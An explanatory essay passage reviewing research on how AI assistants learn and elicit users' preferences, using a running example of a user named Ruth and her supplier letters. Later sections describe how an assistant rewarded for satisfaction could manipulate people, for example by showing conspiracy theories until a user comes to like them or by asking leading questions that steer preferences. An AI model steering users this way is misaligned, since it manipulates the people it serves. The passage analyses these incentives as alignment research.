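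Because the preference changes, no single option is best, so Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure regret against the best fixed code, which is a rule for what the person does in each state of mind and how the assistant responds to each action. Their efficient methods let the two sides earn at least 63% ($1 - 1/e$) of what the best code would have earned, minus a shortfall whose average per round shrinks over time. Over 16 times as many rounds, the total shortfall grows roughly eightfold, so the average per round roughly halves. If the two agree on a way of signalling before they start, the total grows only fourfold. No efficient method can guarantee more than 63% unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

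The guarantee holds however the preferences change, as long as the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. Ruth may want her mail immediately on Monday and not at all on Tuesday, but what she wants on Tuesday can't depend on what the assistant did on Monday.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no method can work in general without that condition. Suppose that on any day Ruth wants all her mail, only urgent mail, or none, and that she has just two buttons. The assistant earns 1 if it does what she wants and 0 otherwise. Over any period, the least common of the three wants comes up on at most a third of the days. In hindsight, a code that gave each of the other two wants its own button would have been right on at least two thirds of the days.

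During play, the assistant can give at most one response to each button more than half the time. Two buttons can therefore signal at most two wants with better than even odds, which leaves at least one want that the assistant understands no more than half the time. If Ruth's want is always the one least likely to be understood, the pair succeed at most half the time on average. The best code succeeds two thirds of the time, so they lose at least one day in six by comparison, for as long as they play. With more buttons, but still too few for all the wants, the same argument gives a larger loss, which approaches one day in two.

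This is a worst case. Ruth's wants may well react to her assistant, but they don't change each morning to whatever its code handles worst. The proof also assumes that she has fewer signals than wants, so it wouldn't apply if she had a third button. It rules out a guarantee that covers every way preferences can react, but an assistant might still cope with the ways they usually do.

A deeper difficulty is with regret itself, which compares what the pair earned with what another code would have earned on the same sequence of wants. If Ruth's wants depend on what the assistant does, another code would have led to different wants, so the comparison describes a history that couldn't have happened. It is then unclear what the best outcome would have been.

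The same doubt applies to the assistant that forces a digest on every square-numbered day. In the bandit, those days reveal a fixed average of 0.7. But people get used to things. If each digest makes the next one a little more agreeable, Ruth may come to prefer digests because the assistant kept sending them, and she might have grown to like some other arrangement if it had forced that on her instead. Her suggestions would look identical whether the digests revealed her preference or created it. An assistant with many users could tell the two apart with the same test as the noise auctions, by starting some people on digests and others on ordinary email and comparing them once everyone has had plenty of both.

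There may also be nothing for Ruth to discover. *Vision* (2026), a paper on assistants that act without being asked, points out that a user may have no fixed preference between two actions, may find several equally acceptable, or may decide on grounds that the assistant can't observe. If digests and ordinary email are equally good for her, the bandit handles the case well, because regret is zero whichever the assistant uses. If what she wants depends on something the assistant can't see, such as whether she has a deadline that day, neither option has a single average for her to learn, and an assistant that settles on one will be wrong whenever she wants the other. It could instead leave the daily choice to her, or ask about the deadline.

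## Questions from a language model to users who have not made up their minds

Asking Ruth about her deadline works because she knows whether she has one. But if her assistant asks how firm she wants to be with a supplier who keeps delivering late, she may have no answer ready. A language model can at least ask the question in ordinary words, follow up on her reply, and make up examples for her to judge.

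Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested whether such questions reveal more than older methods. They gave each of 388 people one of three tasks: deciding which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of characters look like valid email addresses. Each person had five minutes to convey their views. Some wrote a paragraph of instructions. Others replied to GPT-4, which invented examples for them to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open questions. In the article task, two more groups labelled existing news stories. One group's stories were chosen at random, and an active-learning algorithm picked a varied selection for the other.

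Everyone then judged a new set of items, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from what they had said or written. If it put the chance of a "yes" at 80%, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. The researchers measured how far and how fast this score rose above GPT-4's score with no information about the person.

Questions usually worked better than written instructions. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three tasks, although the groups in the bread task were too small to rule out chance. For the articles, open questions also did significantly better than either kind of labelling. People found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing instructions, and often less demanding. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the size of these gains is out of date.

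People also rated, from 1 to 7, how much the chatbot had raised aspects of their preferences that they hadn't considered. The ratings were higher for the bread and email address tasks than for the article task. Li and colleagues attribute this to the trickier cases in the first two tasks. The ratings don't measure how often these new considerations changed people's minds.

The written instructions are better evidence that people didn't fully know their target. People who wrote instructions rated how well they had covered their preferences at 5.3 out of 7 on average before seeing the test articles, and at 3.9 afterwards. For the bread task, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted "user@domain.edu". EvalGen's users also found their criteria only when they saw the outputs.

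### Did the questions change the answers?

Li and colleagues checked whether talking to GPT-4 had shifted people's views. For each test item, the share of "yes" answers was about the same among people who had answered questions as among people who had written instructions.

This check can miss a lot. With about 30 writers and 90 people who answered questions, the gap on any one item would have to exceed roughly 20 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. A question about a starving child might also make some people more lenient about theft and others stricter, which would leave the share unchanged. And the writers had just spent up to five minutes thinking about the subject, so they weren't a group that hadn't considered it.

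Participants could look back at their earlier answers while judging the new items. They were told to ignore any they now disagreed with, but nobody could check whether they did. Anyone who stuck to an earlier answer just to be consistent made GPT-4's questions look more accurate than they were.

Like the theory of learning by asking, the study's formal definition represents each person by a function that already has an answer for every item, so it cannot describe a question that changes the person's answers.

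### When the user can't answer

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) considers users who have not yet worked out what they want. In its example, someone asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson and feels that the draft is wrong but doesn't know why. The assistant asks what tone they want, and they can't say. A very emotional version feels like too much, and a toned-down one feels too distant. They realise only after seeing both that they want something revealing but restrained.

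To train a model for users who have not made up their minds, the researchers built simulated users. Each has a tree of wishes from general to specific, such as "includes an animal", then "a pet", then "a cat". At the start, the user knows only the general wishes and can't express the others. A hidden wish becomes known when the assistant names it or produces a draft that fits it, as long as the user already knows the wish above it. Near misses count as partial progress. A user who knows only that they want a pet therefore gives a vague reply to "What kind of pet?", but "Would you like a cat?" or a story about a cat helps them discover the more specific wish.

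Kim and colleagues compared several versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. One was CollabLLM, which other researchers had trained in 2025 to work with users through follow-up questions and clarifications. The table shows the percentage of wishes each model uncovered within five turns, excluding those that all or none of the models uncovered.

| Version of the model | Creative writing | Technical writing | Drawing |
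|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| Instructed to help users discover what they want | 37.7 | 43.6 | 40.0 |
| CollabLLM | 37.3 | 45.8 | 43.0 |
| DiscoverLLM, fully trained | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |

CollabLLM did worse than the unchanged model on all three tasks because it kept asking the simulated users questions they couldn't answer. The instruction made Llama do worse for the same reason. Given the same instruction, Qwen3-8B offered concrete options, and its creative writing score rose from 35.2% to 39.0%.

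The researchers partly built this result in by programming the users to fail at open questions. The experiment shows which assistant suits people who struggle with such questions, but not how common those people are. In the 2023 study, open questions worked well for articles, perhaps because people have had years to find out what they enjoy reading. But options may well work better for a story that doesn't exist yet.

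Tests with people gave weaker support. Seventy-five people wrote a story, poem or essay with ordinary Qwen, instructed Qwen or DiscoverLLM. The interaction was rated at least 8 out of 10 by 80% of those using ordinary Qwen, 72% of those using instructed Qwen and 84% of those using DiscoverLLM. If the groups were equal in size, only one more person gave DiscoverLLM such a rating than ordinary Qwen (21 versus 20). DiscoverLLM's users finished faster, though, and were happier early on. The comparison did not include CollabLLM.

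One participant said that DiscoverLLM "anticipated what I was thinking". People would say this whether the model had uncovered a wish they already had or supplied one that they then adopted. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation covers only discovery. Each tree comes from an existing story, article or drawing, so the assistant can only find wishes that are already there. The assistant would have more influence over a real user who starts with no direction.

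### Helping too soon

Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) object in *Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* that systems that ask clarifying questions treat the user as an oracle who knows the answer and has merely left it out. The title refers to the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to do his chores and it floods the room.

Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to write to the late supplier. She hasn't decided whether to threaten to leave, negotiate a discount or just ask what is going wrong. The paper describes three things that can go wrong here:

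- *Premature execution* means acting before the user has formed an intent. The assistant immediately writes a polished threat, and so makes Ruth's decision for her.
- *False satisfaction* means that the exchange feels successful but works against the user's longer-term goals. Ruth is relieved to have the letter done, sends it, and loses a supplier she needed.
- *Anchoring* means that an early suggestion limits what the user considers afterwards. Ruth rewrites the letter four times, but every version is a threat.

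Jo and colleagues illustrate the problem with CollabLLM and STaR-GATE, a 2024 method that trains models to ask clarifying questions. They wrote prompts about writing, maths and personal problems, submitted each with and without background about the user, and read the replies. CollabLLM often committed to an answer too early. It asked what the cause was when a student said only that they kept putting off their homework, but when the prompt added that the student was depressed and short of time, it offered reassurance and a list of study techniques. STaR-GATE tended to ask pointless questions, such as one about the writer's social life when it was given a paragraph to improve.

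This was an informal test, with no real users or independent raters. It also doesn't quite test the objection. In the writing cases, the missing background is that the user is a French children's author whose publisher wants a proposal in English. The user knows this and would tell anyone who asked. So the cases show that two systems ask poor questions, but not that good questions fail when the user has no intent. The simulation with trees of wishes comes closer to showing that.

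*Position: Knowing Isn't Understanding* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2026) extends the objection to mixed-initiative assistants, which take the task for granted. Ruth and her assistant could discuss the tone of the letter at length without noticing that her own orders go out late. The paper also warns that an assistant that keeps raising overlooked possibilities can overwhelm or mislead people.

### Fitting the help to the stage

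Jo and colleagues propose that an assistant should identify the user's task and its usual stages, infer which stage the user has reached, offer help that suits it, and then reassess. If Ruth were still framing the problem, the assistant would set out different ways to approach the supplier. It would write a full letter only once she had chosen one. The screen would show which stage the assistant had inferred, and she could go back at any time.

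The proposal is an untested research agenda. Inferring the user's stage looks like the hardest part, because someone who types "write to the supplier" may have decided everything or nothing. Asking takes up the user's time, and Jo and colleagues let developers decide how much of that is acceptable. They also concede that many people want quick results, and that slowing them down for their own good can be paternalistic.

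They suggest a way to measure each failure. For premature execution, the score for a conversation is

$$\sum_{t} e_t\,(1-c_t)\,B_t$$

where $e_t$ is how firmly the assistant commits to one solution at turn $t$, $c_t$ is how clear the user is about what they want (both from 0 to 1), and $B_t$ is the amount of revision that follows. For anchoring, they compare the final text with the assistant's earlier suggestions. For false satisfaction, they take the drop in the user's satisfaction between the end of the conversation and some later date.

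These measures miss some cases. If Ruth has no idea what she wants and sends the first draft unchanged, the score for premature execution is zero because there was no revision. Her anchoring score would be high, but so would the score of a user who knew exactly what they wanted and got it on the first attempt. Varying the first draft, as the noise auctions varied the starting price, would help distinguish these two users. The measure of false satisfaction misses anyone who stays satisfied, even if the assistant's first draft caused their satisfaction.

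### A benchmark in which the user always has a target

Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, measured how well 14 models work out what a vague user wants. (A POMDP is a model of decisions in which part of the situation is hidden, here the user's task.) In the shopping test, for example, a simulated user who wants a particular toy excavator begins with "I need something to keep him busy". The model can talk to the user for up to 15 turns before ranking 15 candidate products, and it succeeds if it ranks the excavator first.

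With the vaguest requests, models succeeded on average 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in coding. Guessing would succeed about 7% of the time. The best results were 54% for shopping and 61% for coding. The researchers switched reasoning off or set it as low as possible, so the same models might do better in normal use. Some models asked hardly any questions. GPT-5.4, for example, settled on an answer after one or two turns on average.

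Fifty people then took the assistant's role for five of the products and succeeded 48% of the time. That figure isn't comparable with the 22 to 32%, because these simulated users began with more detailed requests. On the same products, a typical model succeeded about 25% of the time and the best one 37%. With so few sessions, people's lead over the best model could be due to chance. When the models read the conversations that people had held, their typical success rate rose to 49.5%, so they had lacked good questions rather than the ability to interpret answers.

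Each simulated user has an exact task from the start, and the task stays fixed. Only how much of it the user expresses changes during the conversation. Dai and colleagues say that their simulator can't capture genuine uncertainty or drifting preferences. They did compare it with real people, but those people described tasks they had already completed.

The benchmark therefore measures how well models recover an existing target, and its scoring would not suit a user who doesn't have one. Suppose Ruth wants a present for her nephew, and five of the 15 toys would please her equally. An assistant that always found one of the five would always be right by her standards. If the benchmark had marked only one of them as correct, the same assistant would score 20%, slightly below the models' average.

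Dai and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, by reinforcement learning on the shopping task. Its success rate rose only from 15% to 24%, but the share of conversations that ended with a confident wrong answer fell from 53% to 19%. In most of the other conversations, the model was still wrong but unsure. This improvement would matter to Ruth, because an assistant with a reliable measure of its own doubt could at least hold the letter back.

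### When a question is worth asking

Questions also take up the user's time. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, work out when the answer is worth it. In their model, the user's wishes consist of $n$ choices between two options. For a letter, these might be firm or friendly, long or short, and so on. There are two groups of users with opposite tastes, and each user departs from their group's taste on any one choice with probability $p$. The assistant asks about $k$ choices and guesses the rest. If $B$ of its guesses are wrong, the user's benefit is

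$$U = n - k - B$$

A question subtracts as much benefit as a correct choice adds, so asking helps only if the answer improves the other guesses. Take ten choices, two groups of equal size and a $p$ of 0.1. Without a question, the assistant gets half the choices wrong, so $U$ is 5. After one answer, each remaining choice has an 82% chance ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$) of following the same group's taste as the answer, and the average benefit is $9 \times 0.82 \approx 7.4$. A second question would lower the average benefit, because even if the two answers identified the group for certain, the other eight choices would add at most $8 \times 0.9 = 7.2$.

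When $p$ is 0.4, asking one question lowers the benefit to 4.7, so the assistant should just guess. It should also guess when $p$ is 0.1 but nine users in ten belong to the same group, because following the majority gives an average benefit of 8.2, whereas asking one question gives at most 8.1. But only one choice in ten is then right for users in the minority. Park and colleagues show that a designer who cares about such inequality may want more questions. In data on 5,000 people's tastes in sushi, asking four of ten possible questions gave the highest average benefit, but a designer who strongly dislikes inequality would ask all ten.

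The model assumes that users know their own preferences, and it treats every choice they make in their answers as correct. This fits poorly with one of the paper's examples, a tourist who doesn't know the city or what type of visitor she is.

The assumption is easy to relax, although the paper doesn't do so. Suppose Ruth's answer matches what she would want on reflection with probability $q$. With ten choices, equal groups and a $p$ of 0.1, one question now gives an average benefit of

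$$0.62 + 6.76\,q$$

This exceeds 5, the benefit of guessing, only if $q$ is above about 65%. If she has no idea and answers at random, the benefit is 4, so asking is worse than guessing. An assistant that trusted her answer would still expect a benefit of 7.4.

If Ruth forms her preference while answering, $q$ has no clear meaning, because she had no earlier preference for the answer to match. She may say "firm" on a whim, decide she is a firm sort of person, and be pleased with every firm letter from then on, in which case the question would have helped by making her easier to please.

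### Rewarding an assistant for satisfied users

An assistant that learns from satisfaction could learn to exploit this. DiscoverLLM's training shows how such an incentive might arise. The model earns a point for each new wish the user forms and is penalized for long replies. This is safe with simulated users, because they can only form wishes already in their trees, but with real people the model would also earn points for any wish it talked them into.

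Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this kind of incentive in general in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's reward function can change over time, and the AI's actions can change it. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes this at first, so the AI loses 100 points. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each later showing at 100 points. If the AI scores each round by Bob's preferences at the time, its total is positive by the third round.

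The change can be much milder than Bob's. Suppose Ruth has no view on how to write to suppliers but will come to prefer either firm or friendly letters. The assistant is better at firm ones. The table shows how much she would value each letter compared with having no assistant, which counts as zero.

| | If she comes to prefer firm | If she comes to prefer friendly |
|---|---|---|
| Firm letter | +3 | −1 |
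| Friendly letter | −1 | +2 |

Suppose she is equally likely to settle on either draft when the assistant shows her both without comment. She then gets the kind she has come to like, and her average satisfaction is 2.5. Now suppose the assistant says that firm letters get faster replies and asks whether to make this one firm. If she then settles on firm 90% of the time, her average satisfaction rises to 2.9. An assistant that learns by trial and error will come to ask the leading question, even without any plan to manipulate her.

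### Which Ruth should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of which preferences an AI should serve when a person's preferences change. They don't discuss a case like the letters, but the table below applies their answers to it. The first row combines two of them.

| Preferences that count | Verdict on the leading question |
|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment, or those she has at the end | Better than the neutral one, by 2.9 to 2.5 |
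| Those she has at the start | None, because she has no view yet |
| Those she would have developed without the assistant | Depends on a history that never happened |
| Those she has at each moment, as long as the assistant doesn't alter how they develop | Forbidden, and so is any neutral question that helps her decide |
| Those she has now, counting only the current turn | No gain from leading her, but none from asking her either |
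| One set that somebody picks in advance | Depends on who picks |
| Every set she could come to have | Forbidden, with the figures above |

Each of the first six has a drawback that Carroll and colleagues also find in their own examples. Serving only Ruth's initial preferences can lock them in. If she leaned slightly towards friendly letters because she had just written one, the assistant would hold her to that. Looking only one turn ahead removes the reward for asking a question that helps only with the next letter, which is why CollabLLM scored replies by their effect on later turns. The one-turn limit doesn't even stop the assistant from putting a leading remark and a letter in the same reply.

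The last row is *ParetoUD*, the researchers' own proposal. It accepts a way of behaving only if that behavior is at least as good as doing nothing under every preference the person could come to have. It then rejects any remaining option if another remaining option is better under some of these preferences and equally good under the rest.

With the neutral drafts, half the letters are firm. Someone who prefers firm letters would value that mixture at $(3-1)/2 = 1$, and someone who prefers friendly ones at $(2-1)/2 = 0.5$, so it passes. The leading question makes 90% of the letters firm. Someone who prefers friendly letters would value that mixture at $0.9 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times 2 = -0.7$, so it fails. ParetoUD gives a sensible answer here, because it lets the assistant help her and stops it from pushing her.

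If the wrong kind of letter is worth −4 instead of −1, the neutral drafts are worth −0.5 by firm standards and −1 by friendly ones. No other mixture passes either, because it would need at least 57% firm letters to pass by firm standards and at most 33% to pass by friendly ones. The assistant must therefore do nothing. Yet if it had offered the neutral drafts, Ruth would have liked every letter she received. ParetoUD rejects them because each letter would have displeased her if she had formed the other preference, and anyone who forms a preference could have formed a different one.

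Carroll and colleagues recognise that their method can leave inaction as the only acceptable choice. They also point out that their reward functions evaluate what the AI does but can't directly evaluate a change from one preference to another. Ruth might well approve of making up her mind by comparing two drafts but disapprove of being steered, whichever letter she ends up with.

### Limits on how far an assistant may push

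Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to add such judgements. They hold that influence is unavoidable, since even asking about a preference helps to form it. They argue that an AI should therefore pursue a person's well-being within limits on how it may change that person. They propose five limits but do not test any of them in simulation or with people. Ruth's letters show how each limit might work.

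*Inner coherence* limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values. It would count against the leading question only if firm letters clashed with how Ruth thinks people should treat each other.

*Reflective endorsement* requires that the person doesn't reject the outcome afterwards. If the leading question has persuaded Ruth, she will endorse the firm letter. The test relies on her final preferences, which the assistant has already influenced.

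*Epistemic integrity* forbids the assistant from making her factual beliefs less accurate, so it may not make the remark about faster replies if the remark is false. If the remark is true, the assistant may make it without ever mentioning that friendly letters keep suppliers for longer.

*Bounded influence* limits how far and how fast her preferences may move from where they would be under some baseline. Suppose preferences are scored from −1 for friendly to 1 for firm, and in the baseline she stays undecided, at 0. The leading question moves the average to 0.8, so a limit of 0.5 would rule it out. But because the formula compares averages, an assistant that pushed half its users all the way to firm letters and half all the way to friendly ones would keep the average at 0 and stay within the limit.

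*Empowerment under uncertainty* means that the assistant keeps the person's options open when it is unsure what they want. This fits Ruth best, since the assistant would favour showing her both drafts and asking again next time over treating her first choice as settled. Empowerment is the only one of the five that Kanwal and Tran don't turn into a formula.

A company could fix the limit on influence by comparing the spread of users' preferences as well as their average. It would still need a baseline, and Kanwal and Tran leave open which baseline to use, how to measure distance, and where to set the limits. The neutral drafts are an obvious candidate for the baseline, but they influence Ruth too. Once she has a firm letter and a friendly one in front of her, she will probably choose between them and may never think of phoning the supplier.
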